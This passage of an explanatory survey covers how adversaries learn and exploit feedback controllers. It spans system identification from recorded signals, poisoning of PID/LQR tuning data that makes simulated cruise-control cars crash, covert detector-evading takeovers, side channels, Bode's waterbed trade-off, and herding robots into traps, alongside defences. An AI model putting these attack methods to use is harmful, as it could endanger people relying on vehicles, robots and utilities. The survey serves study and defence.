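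One argument for the principle is that designs are hard to hide. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) compares hiding an algorithm with hiding a key. Both are strings of bits in a computer, but the algorithm is harder to hide because it also has to run. A control law has to run too, so the same argument applies to it.

The other main argument is that secrecy keeps away the people who would report flaws. Park and Park model this as a game in which hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Some hackers report what they find and others exploit it, and the exploiters tend to gain more. Closed systems are harder to examine, so they attract mainly hackers who expect a large reward, who are disproportionately exploiters. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, an exploiter is more likely to find the flaws first in a closed system than in an open one.

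The proof requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems at no cost, and its result may not hold if everyone faces even a small cost. The need for many hackers matters more for physical systems. Many people look for flaws in a popular web browser, but the controller of a single waterworks may attract no well-meaning hackers, in which case publishing its design would mostly help attackers.

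Physical systems give secrecy some other advantages. An operator can replace a leaked key in minutes but cannot easily replace a dam, so an adversary who learns how the dam behaves can use that knowledge for decades. Encryption is not always a good substitute for secrecy about the design. Anand and colleagues warn that it can introduce delays and rounding errors that may make a control loop unstable. *Wyner wiretap-like encoding scheme for cyber-physical systems* (2021) proposes a defence that relies on the operator knowing the plant better than an eavesdropper does. The controller can send the plant secret messages without cryptography, but only while the eavesdropper's model of the plant is too poor to recover them.

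A key built into a physical object can also leak. *Threshold-based Obfuscated Keys with Quantifiable Security against Invasive Readout* (2017) describes a chip whose design is public except for the properties of certain transistors, which store the key. An attacker can measure those transistors, though imperfectly. With enough good measurements, the attacker can use the chip's public error-correction scheme to recover the rest of the key.

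*Increased security through open source* (2008) points out that Kerckhoffs's principle dates from a time when a system's design and its implementation were nearly the same, and raises the question of whether it now covers both. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) proposes a general rule against relying on obscurity, with exceptions for certain hardware. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes obscurity as the main protection, which Kerckhoffs warned against, from obscurity as one measure among many. This last distinction seems the most useful for controllers, because a designer can keep the control law private and still check how well the controller would perform if an adversary learned it.

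### The imagined adversary

In some theories the adversary is imaginary. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2004), the economists Lars Peter Hansen, Thomas Sargent and colleagues study a decision-maker who has a single model of the world and does not fully trust it. They consider alternative models that would be hard to tell apart from it with limited data, and add a "malevolent second agent" who picks the worst one. The agent helps the decision-maker find out how badly a rule could perform if the original model is wrong.

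One step of the small plant shows how this changes a decision. Let the model predict no disturbance, so that w = 0. The controller chooses u to minimise, and the imagined agent chooses w to maximise, the quantity

u² + (x + u + w)² − θw²

The last term penalizes the agent for departing from the model, with weight θ. If θ is greater than 1, the agent's best choice is w = (x + u)/(θ − 1), and the controller's is u = −θx/(2θ − 1). When θ is very large, the agent barely acts and the controller corrects about half the error. At θ = 2 it corrects two-thirds, and at θ = 1.5 three-quarters. A designer who trusts the model less chooses a smaller θ, and the controller then corrects more of the error.

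Hansen and colleagues also show that a single decision-maker who trusts the model, but is more averse to risk in a particular way, will arrive at the same rule without a second agent. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent separate doubts about whether each candidate model is accurate from doubts about how probable each one is, and neither kind of doubt involves an adversary.

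A real opponent can forge a sensor reading, wait until the designer has stopped looking, or attack in several places at once, so its behaviour need not fit any model that resembles the designer's. Teixeira, Sou and colleagues (2015) point out in *Secure Control Systems* that ordinary faults have no intent and that engineers assume they are not coordinated, whereas attackers can coordinate. A controller designed to tolerate modelling errors may therefore still be open to attack, and its designers' use of a worst-case method is no evidence that they expected an opponent.

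### Planting a flaw instead of finding one

An adversary with access to the design process can create a weakness instead of having to find one. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) does this to two of the most common types of controller, PID and LQR. A PID controller responds to the error, its running total and its rate of change. An LQR controller is designed to minimise a quantity such as the sum of x² and u². Engineers often tune both from recordings of how the plant behaves, and *BADControl* tampers with those recordings.

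The attacker changes a limited share of the data points, each by a small amount, searching for the changes that most increase the tuned controller's worst-case amplification, the largest factor by which the controlled system magnifies an oscillation of any frequency. The attacker rejects changes that would make the system unstable, since engineers would notice that. The resulting controller seems to work normally until someone supplies an oscillation at a frequency the system strongly magnifies.

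In a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, the attacker creates the oscillation by speeding up and slowing down further along the road. In simulations where the attacker accelerated at no more than 3 m/s², the tampered cars crashed in 33% of runs with PID and 78% with LQR. When the attacker accelerated at up to 5 m/s², they crashed every time. Cars with untampered controllers never crashed. A tool that searches for dangerous situations found only one crash in 30 trials, so ordinary testing could easily miss the flaw.

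For lane-keeping, the attacker put patches on the road that disturbed the car's estimate of its position. Tampered cars crossed into the next lane by 62% of their width with PID and 43% with LQR. The figure for untampered cars was 0%, but it is less informative because Burbano and colleagues chose the attack's strength so that an untampered car would just touch the line.

The experiments show that the tampering caused the crashes, but not that an untampered controller is safe from an adversary who studies it, because the researchers tested the untampered cars with a manoeuvre meant for the tampered ones. The researchers also propose two defences. One adds a penalty when tuning PID controllers, and the other tunes LQR controllers while capping the worst-case amplification for every change to the data up to a set size. A cap like this might also help against an adversary who looks for a natural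 weakness, because it limits the effect of any oscillation.

### Energy, reach, time and stealth

Some disturbances would overwhelm any controller, so a guarantee has to assume some limit on the adversary. A common choice is to limit the attack's energy, which is the sum of the squares of the false signals. Anand and colleagues describe a measure of the worst damage a hidden attack can do. This measure can be infinite without an energy limit, but is finite for every stable control loop with one.

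Reach is the number of signals an adversary can alter. An adversary who falsifies the speed reading of an electric motor may also have to falsify the torque reading to avoid detection, since the operator knows which speeds and torques can occur together. In a standard test model of a power grid, hiding an attack on one generator requires control of two to six other actuators, depending on the generator. As a rough guide, Anand and colleagues treat attacks that need fewer signals as more likely.

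Some attacks also need time to build up. In the small plant with a gain of 0.1, a steady push of 1 eventually produces an error of 10, but the error is only 6.5 after ten steps and takes 22 steps to reach 9. An operator who notices the push within a few steps avoids most of the harm.

Many adversaries want to stay undetected, which limits them further. An attack is stealthy if it never sets off the alarm, but it can still do a lot of harm if the alarm depends on the wrong measurement. Anand and colleagues give the example of seven connected water tanks with an alarm that monitors only the first. An adversary who tampers with the signals to the pumps can push the water in the sixth tank far from its proper level without setting off the alarm.

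Santi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs*, worked out how much harm an adversary can do without being caught. Their adversary has taken over an actuator, knows the controller's policy and carries out different actions from the ones ordered. The controller sees every state of the plant but learns the total cost only at the end. If the contest goes on forever, the adversary escapes detection only if it leaves the probabilities of moving between states unchanged. It can still do harm if two actions have the same effect on the state but one costs more, as when a pump delivers the right amount of water but wastes electricity.

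Any other deviation eventually reveals the adversary, but a short attack may end before the controller has enough evidence to detect it. An adversary who needs to cause only one crash may not care if the operator later works out what happened.

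## How an adversary learns the system and its controller

Suppose an adversary has no description of a controller but can record the plant's state and the control at every step. If the control law is linear and has no memory, u = −Kx, each record gives an equation in which only K is unknown. For a plant with n state variables, n records are enough, provided that no recorded state is a weighted sum of the others. The adversary puts the n states in the columns of a matrix X and the corresponding controls in the columns of a matrix U, then computes K exactly as K = −UX⁻¹.

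The state of a cart on a track is its position p and velocity v. The next position is p + v, and the next velocity is v + u, where u is the control. The control law is u = −(k₁p + k₂v). An observer sees the cart at rest at position 10 with a control of −1, so k₁ must be 0.1. One step later, the cart is at position 10 with velocity −1, and the control is −0.3, so k₂ must be 0.7 and the observer now knows the whole law.

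An observer who starts watching late may learn less. With these gains, the cart soon settles into an approach in which its velocity stays close to −0.2 times its position. Each new record is then almost a multiple of the last, and all of them give the same equation, k₁ − 0.2k₂ = −0.04. The true gains satisfy this equation, but so do k₁ = 0 and k₂ = 0.2, so the observer can predict the rest of the approach but not how the cart would respond to a shove. The first shove would break this pattern and reveal both gains.

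Disturbances therefore don't hide a control law from someone who sees both state and control. Errors in the adversary's own readings are more of an obstacle. In the small plant with a gain of 0.5 and coin-toss pushes, the average of x² is 4/3. If the adversary watches through a camera whose errors have an average square of 1/3, the best-fitting line gives a gain of 0.4 instead of 0.5, however long the recording is. The adversary can correct for this if it knows the average square of the camera's errors, or avoid the problem by tapping the wire from the sensor.

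If the adversary sees the state but not the control, disturbances make its estimate of the gain inexact. It can still fit a line to successive states, since x(k+1) = (1 − g)·x(k) + w(k). After N steps the typical error in the estimated gain is about √(g(2 − g)/N), which for a gain of 0.5 is 0.09 after 100 steps. This error doesn't depend on the size of the disturbances, because larger ones add more noise to each step but also move the state further. An adversary that only needs to know whether the gain is above or below 1 can stop much sooner. For a gain of 0.5, the typical error after 12 steps is 0.25, so the gain is two typical errors below 1.

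### Memory and change

Many controllers respond to more than the present reading. A PI controller, for example, works like a PID controller without the rate-of-change term. Because it keeps a running total of errors, the same error can lead to different controls on different occasions. Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulate an electric motor with a controller of this kind. Nobody outside can see its running total, but the total disappears when one control is subtracted from the next:

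u(k) = u(k−1) + 0.1701·e(k) − 0.1673·e(k−1)

Here e is the difference between the desired speed and the actual one. An adversary who can record e and u needs only three independent records to find the three coefficients. The same method works on other linear controllers with memory, but there are more coefficients to find and the records must cover a longer history.

An adversary who knows the control law may still not know what the controller's memory currently holds. *On the confidentiality of controller states under sensor attacks* (2020) shows when an adversary who knows the full model and reads every measurement can work out the memory's contents. One way is to run a copy of the controller on the same measurements. If the memory fades by half at each step, an initial error of 8 in the copy shrinks to 4, then 2, and soon almost nothing. If the controller's own dynamics are unstable, such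 errors grow instead, and the adversary cannot obtain a perfect estimate. But an unstable controller puts basic limits on how well the loop can perform, so the paper recommends one only where the plant needs it anyway.

A control law that changes over time limits how much data the adversary can use. If the small plant's gain changes every 20 steps, an adversary who sees only the state can never estimate a gain near 0.5 to better than about 0.2. But an adversary who also sees the control can calculate each new gain in one step, so the changes give no protection.

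The adversary may also not know the form of the law. He and colleagues note that the problem is ordinary parameter estimation if the observer knows the form, but may call for machine learning otherwise. A flexible learning method can fit almost any law, but it needs more data and is reliable only near situations covered by that data.

### The controller or the plant

Most research on this subject is about learning the plant rather than the controller. The two are easy to confuse, because a recording of a working loop contains both. Let the small plant have two unknown coefficients:

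x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + w(k)

With u = −g·x, this becomes x(k+1) = (a − bg)·x(k) + w(k). An adversary who sees only the state learns the single number a − bg, which describes the plant and controller together. This number is enough for choosing harmful disturbances, since it determines how the effect of each disturbance decays. To take over the loop by replacing the controller's signals with its own, the adversary needs to know a and b separately, because the plant's response to those signals depends on both. It needs the same knowledge to forge convincing sensor readings, which is why research on covert attacks concentrates on the plant.

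An adversary that also sees the control can work out g immediately but still cannot separate a from b, because the control is always −g times the state. With g = 0.5, a plant with a = 1 and b = 1 produces exactly the same records as one with a = 1.5 and b = 2. The adversary can tell them apart if something makes the control vary independently of the present state, such as a new target level, a controller that uses earlier readings, or a different gain. A designer who keeps changing the gain to hide the control law may therefore reveal a and b.

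Yuan and Mo consider an eavesdropper on a control loop with several sensors and actuators. They compare its task to a known-plaintext attack in cryptography, in which a codebreaker has both a message and its encrypted form and tries to find the key. Here the control signal is the message, the sensor data are the encrypted form, and the plant is the key. The eavesdropper records both signals long enough to estimate how strongly they vary together at each frequency, then infers a model of the plant from those estimates.

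In loops where the controller's memory breaks the tie between a and b, the eavesdropper can recover the effect of each actuator if the controller moves the actuators independently. To prevent this, Yuan and Mo designed a "low-rank" controller, which moves the actuators only in certain fixed combinations. For example, a tank might have two pumps, with the second always running at half the rate of the first. If the pumps raise the level by b₁ and b₂ per unit of flow, the eavesdropper sees only the combined effect, b₁ + 0.5b₂. When this is 2, the pumps might have effects of 1 and 2, or 1.5 and 1, and the eavesdropper cannot tell which, however much it records.

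An adversary who believes the wrong pair of values for the pumps' effects will mispredict the level if it runs the second pump alone, and its forged readings will not match what the operator expects. If it keeps the pumps in their usual proportion, it will predict the level correctly, because it knows their combined effect exactly. The low-rank design therefore protects better against misuse of single actuators than against misuse of the usual combination. The design also stops working once the adversary can move a pump itself and watch the result.

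This defence worsens performance because the controller can no longer use its actuators freely. Yuan and Mo measured the loss on 1,000 random plants, each with 15 state variables, 10 sensors and 10 actuators. They used the standard measure, a weighted average of squared errors and squared control effort. Its median rose by 6% when the controller had only 5 independent combinations of actuators instead of 10. Ten actuators on a random plant probably overlap a good deal in what they do, so the loss would be larger in a plant where each actuator has a job that no other can do. A plant with a single actuator cannot use the defence.

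*Unidentifiability of System Dynamics* (2023) adds that an adversary may be able to predict a plant's behaviour without knowing all its parameters. For example, if the flow through a valve depends only on the product of the valve's size and the water pressure, an adversary who knows the product can predict the flow without knowing either figure. The designer therefore has to hide the plant's behaviour as well as its parameters. For linear plants that the controls can fully steer and the sensors fully reveal, the paper proves that hiding the behaviour is equivalent to designing a low-rank controller.

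### Listening first, then taking over

How much listening does an adversary need? *Learning-based attacks in cyber-physical systems*, whose intruder listens and then takes over the loop, answers this for a plant with one unknown number. In the paper Khojasteh, Khina, Franceschetti and Javidi use the plant

X(k+1) = a·X(k) + U(k) + W(k)

where W is random noise from a bell curve. The controller knows a. The intruder knows everything about the plant except a, and reads both X and U.

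After listening for L steps, the intruder has an estimate â of a. It then takes over and sends the controller false readings from a simulated plant, which uses â in place of a and responds to the controller's signals as a real plant would. If â equaled a exactly, the controller could not detect the intruder from the readings.

The detector uses the controller's knowledge of a to predict each reading, then subtracts the prediction from the reading it receives. In normal operation the difference is just the noise W, so the average of its square should be close to the variance of W. The alarm goes off if the average differs from that variance by more than δ. During an attack the difference also contains (â − a) times the fake reading, which raises the average by (â − a)²/β, where 1/β is the mean square of the fake readings. In a long test, the intruder therefore goes undetected exactly when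 its estimate â is within √(δβ) of a.

An intruder who estimates a by least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, has at least this chance of escaping:

1 − 2/(1 + δβ)^(L/2)

In the paper's first example, a is 1, the noise has variance 1, the control is −0.88 times the reading and δ is 0.1. This makes δβ about 0.099, so the estimate may be wrong by as much as 0.31. The formula is very conservative because it holds for any control law that keeps the fake readings' mean square finite. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the actual chance, based on the usual error of a least-squares fit.

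| Steps of listening | Guaranteed chance of escape | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

Khojasteh and colleagues also derive a limit on what any learning method can achieve, which uses information theory. Suppose that all the intruder knows beforehand is that a lies somewhere between −R and R, with every value equally likely. To escape it must locate a to within √(δβ), which takes about log₂(R/√(δβ)) bits of information. If the recorded signals contain I bits about a, the chance of escape averaged over all values of a is at most

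(I + 1) / log₂(R/√(δβ))

With R = 10 and a tolerated error of 0.31, the intruder needs about 5 bits. If the recording contains only 1 bit, the chance of escape is at most 2/5. The limit is less useful when the intruder starts with a good idea of a. In the paper's comparison of the two bounds, a lies between −0.9 and 0.9 and the tolerated error is 0.33. The limit is then at least 0.69 even if the recording contains no information, although an intruder who guessed that a is zero would escape only 37% of the time.

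The researchers ran the first example 500 times with tests of up to 800 steps. Intruders who listened for longer escaped more often, and with 400 steps of listening their success rate approached 1 as the test grew longer. An intruder who learned for 8 steps did better than one who replayed a 20-step recording in a loop, because the loop repeats the same 20 noise values, and their average square is often far from the true variance however long the test lasts. Learning also did better than replay in a plant with two state variables and in one with a nonlinear response, where the intruder used a flexible statistical method because it did not know the form of the equation. The researchers suggest that a complicated nonlinear response could be a defence, since it takes more data to learn.

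These success rates depend heavily on the detector. Narrowing its band by cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 would catch smaller errors and make the intruder listen about ten times as long for the same guaranteed chance of success. But with δ at 0.1 and a test of 800 steps, the detector already raises a false alarm in about one run in twenty. Keeping that rate with δ at 0.01 would take a test of 80,000 steps, and the plant could be badly damaged before the test finished.

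A better detector would check whether the remainders rise and fall with the readings, as they do when â is wrong. Over 800 hijacked steps, this check could measure the intruder's error to within about 0.035, so it would usually catch an error of 0.1, which the variance test tends to miss however long it runs. Khojasteh and colleagues leave the search for the best detector to future work.

### How long the intruder can hide

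A second paper with the same main title, *Learning-based attacks in cyber-physical systems*, by Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti, drops the assumption of a particular detector and analyzes how long an intruder can stay hidden from a controller that uses the readings as well as possible. That time depends on how fast evidence builds up. Each step adds, on average, the square of the intruder's error times the square of the fake reading, divided by twice the noise variance. The controller can decide once the total reaches log(1/ε), where a smaller ε means more confidence.

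Suppose the noise and the fake readings both have a mean square of 1, and the controller wants to be about 95% sure, which corresponds to ε = 0.01. In this plant, an intruder typically needs about 100 steps of listening to reduce the error in its estimate to 0.1, and it can then stay hidden for about 920 steps. After about 400 steps of listening, the error is typically 0.05 and the intruder can stay hidden for about 3,700 steps. In both cases it can hide for roughly nine times as long as it listened. Rangi and colleagues prove the general result that the listening time must grow in proportion to the time the intruder wants to stay hidden.

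The controller can shorten this time by using larger controls, which lead to larger readings in which a given error shows up sooner, but this takes more energy. The paper gives a minimum energy for control laws whose signals are on average at least as large as the readings they produce. The average squared control must be at least 9.2 to catch an intruder with an error of 0.1 within 100 steps, whereas it is normally 1 in the small plant with a gain of 1. Catching the intruder twice as fast takes at least twice the energy, and catching one with half the error takes four times as much. Because the start of an attack can't be predicted, the controller has to use this energy all the time.

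### Noise that slows learning, and noise that speeds it up

A seemingly easy defence is to add a random signal to the control. Khojasteh and colleagues tried this with noise of variance 9 and 16, in a plant whose own noise had variance 1. For any given listening time, intruders escaped detection less often when the controller added noise, and least often with the stronger noise.

It is not clear why the simulated intruders did worse with added noise. Khojasteh and colleagues say the noise made the intruder's estimate worse. Rangi and colleagues, who report a similar simulation, say it made the fake readings larger and the errors in them easier to spot. The formulas above support only the second explanation. With added noise of variance 9, the tolerated error falls from 0.32 to 0.10. But the intruder reads the whole control signal and can subtract the noise, while the larger swings of the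 state make the effect of *a* easier to measure. Its typical error therefore shrinks in the same proportion, and by this reasoning the two effects cancel.

Khojasteh and colleagues warn that strong noise can speed up an intruder's learning. Engineers deliberately disturb a plant to learn how it responds, and a controller that adds random noise may help an intruder learn the same thing.

They therefore propose a signal that cancels part of the state's predictable movement. The recording then contains less evidence about a, which lowers the upper limit on the intruder's chance of success. In simulations with a = 1 and a basic control of −0.5 times the reading, the signal reduced the intruder's success but raised the average of x² + u². The small plant shows why the average rises. Cancelling more of each error has much the same effect as raising the gain towards 1, and raising the gain beyond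 0.62 increases the average of u² more than it reduces the average of x².

The shape of the added signal also matters. Fernandes and colleagues trained 30 neural networks to predict their simulated motor, then computed which small changes to its recorded speed would most increase the networks' errors. New networks trained on the altered recordings predicted the motor's actual behavior less accurately than networks trained on recordings with random noise of the same strength. The changes also worsened the results of a standard identification method that does not use neural networks. Fernandes and colleagues intend the changes for decoy systems because they could disturb the process in a working plant.

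The problem gets harder if the controller does not know the value of a either. Both sides then learn from the same recording, and the aim is for the controller to learn quickly while slowing the intruder's learning. The controller's one advantage is that it knows which part of the control signal it added for secrecy, while the intruder sees only the whole signal. Khojasteh and colleagues describe this problem but do not solve it.

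### Watching and probing

An adversary who only listens has to wait for the plant's behaviour to change. A motor that runs at constant speed for a week reveals little after the first hour. Fernandes and colleagues point out that most of the information comes just after a change in the target speed, so a passive adversary may need a long recording if such changes are rare. In plants with several state variables, some control signals never reveal certain parts of the behaviour, however long they continue. Control engineers call a signal "persistently exciting" if it is varied enough to reveal all of the behaviour. Operators can avoid such signals to slow an eavesdropper, but this makes it harder to keep their own models up to date.

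An adversary can instead cause the informative events itself, by disturbing the plant or by stepping in front of a robot to see when it turns away. Probing is faster, but it makes the system behave abnormally, which the operator may detect. Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks*, report that in noise-free simulations of a motor, an adversary gradually learned the plant without setting off a simple alarm.

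Encryption makes it harder to learn the system by listening. *Sample Identifying Complexity of Encrypted Control Systems Under Least Squares Identification* (2022) considers an adversary who must break the encryption of each recorded sample before using it to estimate the plant. The adversary has to break fewer samples when they are less noisy. Encryption does not necessarily prevent probing, because in the systems the paper studies, the encryption method and the public key are normally published. An adversary inside the server that computes the controls can therefore encrypt its own inputs and send them to the plant.

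### Side channels

Everything so far depends on signals the controller has to send or receive. An implementation also gives off signals that nobody designed, including its computing time, power use, heat and sound, which security researchers call side channels. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that attackers could recover secret keys by measuring how long a device took to compute with them.

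Kocher's result is about keys, and how far it applies to control laws depends on the implementation. Multiplying a reading by a fixed gain takes about the same time whatever the reading is, so the timing reveals almost nothing. A controller that searches for the best plan at each step may take longer when the plant is close to a safety limit. Someone who timed its replies could then tell when the plant was near that limit, even if every message was encrypted. Sending each control signal at a fixed point in the cycle hides the computing time from anyone watching the network, but not from someone who can measure the processor's power use.

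## How knowledge of a controller is turned into harm

With a gain of 1.9, the controller in the small plant overcorrects badly. Without interference, an error of 5 becomes −4.5, then 4.05, then about −3.6, and dies out slowly. An opponent who knows this can always push in the direction the controller is about to send the state. The first push turns −4.5 into −5.5, and the next makes the error almost 6. With pushes no larger than 1, the opponent can drive the error towards 10. Equally hard pushes that always went in the same direction would hardly move the state.

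### What the gain is worth to an opponent

These figures follow from the weighted sum in the background section. At a gain of 1.9, each step multiplies the old state by −0.9, so in the long run

x(k) = w(k−1) − 0.9·w(k−2) + 0.81·w(k−3) − 0.729·w(k−4) + …

If every push is +1, the terms mostly cancel. The sum is 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, which equals 1/1.9, or about 0.53. If the pushes alternate between +1 and −1, every term has the same sign, and the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 1/0.1, or 10. If a coin toss decides the sign of each push, the expected squared error is the sum of the squared weights, which is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, so the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 2.3.

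At a gain of 0.1, each step multiplies the old state by +0.9. The weights have the same sizes as before but are all positive, so the constant push now gives 10 and the alternating push gives 0.53. The figure for random pushes stays the same because it doesn't depend on the signs of the weights. At a gain of 1, only the latest push has any weight.

| Gain | Constant push | Random pushes | Alternating push |
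|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 2.3 | 10 |

Knowing the controller helps an opponent most when the controller responds very unevenly to different patterns of disturbance. Controllers with gains of 0.1 and 1.9 perform equally well against random pushes, but each is almost immune to one kind of push and very weak against another. An opponent who mistakes one gain for the other does one-nineteenth of the damage of an opponent who identifies the gain correctly.

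The comparison with random pushes somewhat overstates the value of knowing the gain, because an opponent can attack deliberately without knowing it. Suppose the opponent knows only that the gain is either 0.1 or 1.9. It can push by +1 on every second step and not push in between. Only every second weight then counts, and those weights (1, 0.81, 0.66 and so on) are positive at both gains, so the error reaches about 5.3 in either case. This hedged attack produces more than twice the error of random pushes, and learning the gain nearly doubles the error again.

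An opponent who can see the state doesn't have to hedge for long, because two pushes of +1 are enough to tell a gain of 0.1 from a gain of 1.9. Starting from zero, they move the state to 1.9 if the gain is 0.1, but only to 0.1 if the gain is 1.9.

### Why suppressing one disturbance amplifies another

Constant and alternating pushes are the two ends of a range of oscillations. Engineers describe each oscillation by the angle θ that it turns through in one step. This is 0° for a constant push, 90° for a push that repeats every four steps, and 180° for an alternating push. The amplification is the size of the resulting oscillation in the state divided by the size of the push. For the small plant it is

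1 / √(1 − 2(1 − g)·cos θ + (1 − g)²)

At a gain of 1.9, the amplification is 0.53 when the disturbance's phase advances 0° per step, 0.74 at 90°, 5.2 at 170° and 10 at 180°. The peak is narrow, so an opponent whose rhythm is off by 10° per step loses about half the effect. In the small plant, the peak is always at 0° or 180°, so an opponent needs to know little to find it. The opponent needs a better model when the plant has more state variables, because the peak can then be anywhere.

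Random pushes contain all frequencies equally, so the amplification they produce is a kind of average across frequencies. At a gain of 1.9, that average is 2.3, and the amplification exceeds it at only about 14% of frequencies. An engineer who tests with random pushes could easily miss how high the peak is.

A designer cannot lower the whole curve. For every gain between 0 and 2, the logarithm of the amplification averages zero over all frequencies, so if the amplification is below 1 at some frequencies, it must be above 1 at others. More elaborate linear controllers cannot bring the average below zero either, because the latest push always reaches the state with a weight of 1 before any controller can respond to it. A flat curve has the lowest possible peak, and in this plant that requires a gain of 1.

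Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published the general form of this trade-off in 1945, in work on feedback amplifiers. It concerns the sensitivity S, which is the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback, at a given frequency ω. Where S is below 1 the controller helps, and where S is above 1 it makes things worse. Bode's sensitivity integral, in its modern form, is

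∫₀^∞ log|S(ω)| dω = π·(p₁ + p₂ + …)

The logarithm is natural, and each p is the growth rate of an unstable part of the system, meaning a part whose errors would grow without feedback. If there are no such parts, the right-hand side is zero, so a controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it somewhere else.

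The formula holds when the plant and controller are linear and do not change over time, the closed loop is stable, and the combined response of plant and controller falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. Most physical loops meet this last condition because motors and sensors cannot keep up with very fast signals. In a loop that works in steps, like the small plant's, a delay of at least one step replaces it.

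The trade-off arises because a controller responds to a measurement that is already slightly old. This delay hardly matters against a slow disturbance, which is still pushing the same way when the correction arrives. But if the disturbance has reversed in the meantime, the correction adds to it. Without a controller, a push alternating between +1 and −1 would move the small plant's state back and forth between 0 and 1. With a gain of 1.9, the state swings between −10 and 10. The controller causes nearly all of the damage, so switching it off would be the best defence against this particular attack.

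Bode's integral leads to a high peak because practical limits on speed keep a designer from spreading the amplification thinly over a very wide range of frequencies. Suppose a designer wants to cut disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second, but the motors are too slow for the feedback to have any effect above 3 radians per second. The suppression contributes log(1/10), or −2.3, to the integral. The band from 1 to 3 must offset this, so log S has to average at least 1.15 there, and disturbances somewhere in that band grow by a factor of at least 3.2. If the plant also has an unstable part with a growth rate of 1 per second, the band must contribute a further π, and the peak is at least 15.

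A sensible designer puts the amplification at frequencies where ordinary disturbances are weak. This does little harm in a ship's autopilot or a water tank, because wind and rain don't concentrate at the peak. An adversary who has learned the loop can concentrate a disturbance there, so the designer's choice of frequencies no longer protects the plant. The *BADControl* attack on cruise control raised such a peak by tampering with the tuning data, then exploited it. Robust control keeps the peak low by design, which somewhat reduces everyday performance.

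### Herding a robot into a trap

Bode's integral covers only linear controllers, but pushes can also add up when the control law has no simple formula. Almost every mobile robot needs a rule for avoiding obstacles. A single obstacle causes a small detour, after which the robot turns back towards its goal. *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker that poses as an obstacle and causes a series of these detours to lead the robot to a place the attacker has chosen, such as a pothole, a cage or an area without radio contact.

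The attacker is a robot that starts with no model of the victim. It first learns how far the victim can see by approaching from straight ahead, a little closer on each attempt, until the victim turns. It then finds the edges of the victim's field of view in a similar way from each side. After each encounter, the victim heads straight for its goal again, so the attacker records these paths and locates the goal where they cross.

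Next the attacker moves to random positions within the victim's view. At each position it records the distance and direction between the two robots, the victim's speed and heading, and how far the victim then moves and turns. It fits a model to these records using support vector regression, a standard method for learning a curve from examples. The attacker can now predict the victim's next move for any position the attacker might take.

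To herd the victim, the attacker samples positions it could reach in time, predicts the victim's response to each, and moves to the one that should bring the victim closest to the trap. Then it repeats the calculation. In a second version, which uses fewer moves, the attacker stands still while the victim is approaching the trap and moves only when the victim starts to turn back to its goal. Li and colleagues suggest this is stealthier, since an obstacle that never goes away might set off an alarm.

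In this first version of the study, the researchers assume that the attacker is faster than the victim and observes it without error, and that the victim cannot detect or counter the attack. They tested the method only in simulation. A revised version, *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance* (2019), allows for random errors in the attacker's observations and adds trials with real robots. It still assumes that the victim responds only to the current position and motion of nearby obstacles. A victim that remembered being followed would require a more complicated model.

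The simulated victims used two common avoidance methods. One compares many possible speeds and turns and picks the best, and the other treats obstacles as if they repelled the robot. The table gives the results for a car-like victim using the first method.

| Trap | Attack | Steps | Steps in which the attacker moved | Victim's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Continuous | 89 | not given | 5.52 m |
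| Near | Fewer moves | 169 | 20 | 6.56 m |
| Far | Continuous | 296 | not given | 18.35 m |
| Far | Fewer moves | 509 | 78 | 20.43 m |

The attacker stood still whenever it could, so it moved in only 12% to 15% of the steps, while the victim's path grew by 11% to 19%. Continuous attacks also worked against a victim that could move in any direction and used the repulsion method.

A cruder simulated attacker predicted the victim's next move and simply ran ahead in that direction. It could not keep the victim under control, because it did not plan where it would need to be next and its prediction errors built up. This suggests that an attacker who knows the victim's rule also needs a way to search for the best use of it. The comparison is weaker evidence about the value of the knowledge itself, because both attackers could predict the victim's moves. A fairer test of that value would compare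 the planned attack with an obstacle that moved at random, or with an attacker that had a wrong model of the victim.

The real trials used two small robots in an area of 5 by 3 metres. The attacker could move at about 43 centimetres per second, twice as fast as the victim. From 200 observations, it estimated the position of the victim's goal to within about 8 centimetres. It also estimated that the victim could detect obstacles 73 centimetres away, when the real figure was 65. The attack still worked despite these errors, even with other obstacles in the way. In the continuous attack, the victim travelled about 1.48 metres to the trap, which was 1.22 metres away in a straight line. In the version with fewer moves, the attacker was active 44% of the time.

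The hardware results show that the attack can work outside a simulation, but not how reliably. The paper describes one run of each kind and gives no success rate. Ceiling cameras tracked both robots, giving the attacker a better view than it would usually have in a street or a warehouse. The victim counted as having reached the trap when it was within about 22 centimetres of it, a little more than the robot's width.

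Li and colleagues prove that the continuous attack succeeds for a wide range of trap positions. For car-like victims, the proof leaves out some positions because they cannot turn sharply enough. If the victim can move in any direction, the trap can be anywhere, but the attacker has to be more agile to keep up.

The study provides good evidence that an outsider can learn a control law by watching a controller act, and can use that knowledge to do harm. The attacker needed no access to the victim's software, radio link or sensors. Designers cannot simply remove the weakness, because a robot that ignored nearby objects would crash into them. The study offers no evidence that anyone wants to herd robots into traps, since the researchers supplied the adversary themselves.

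### The snake that uses a fish's escape reflex

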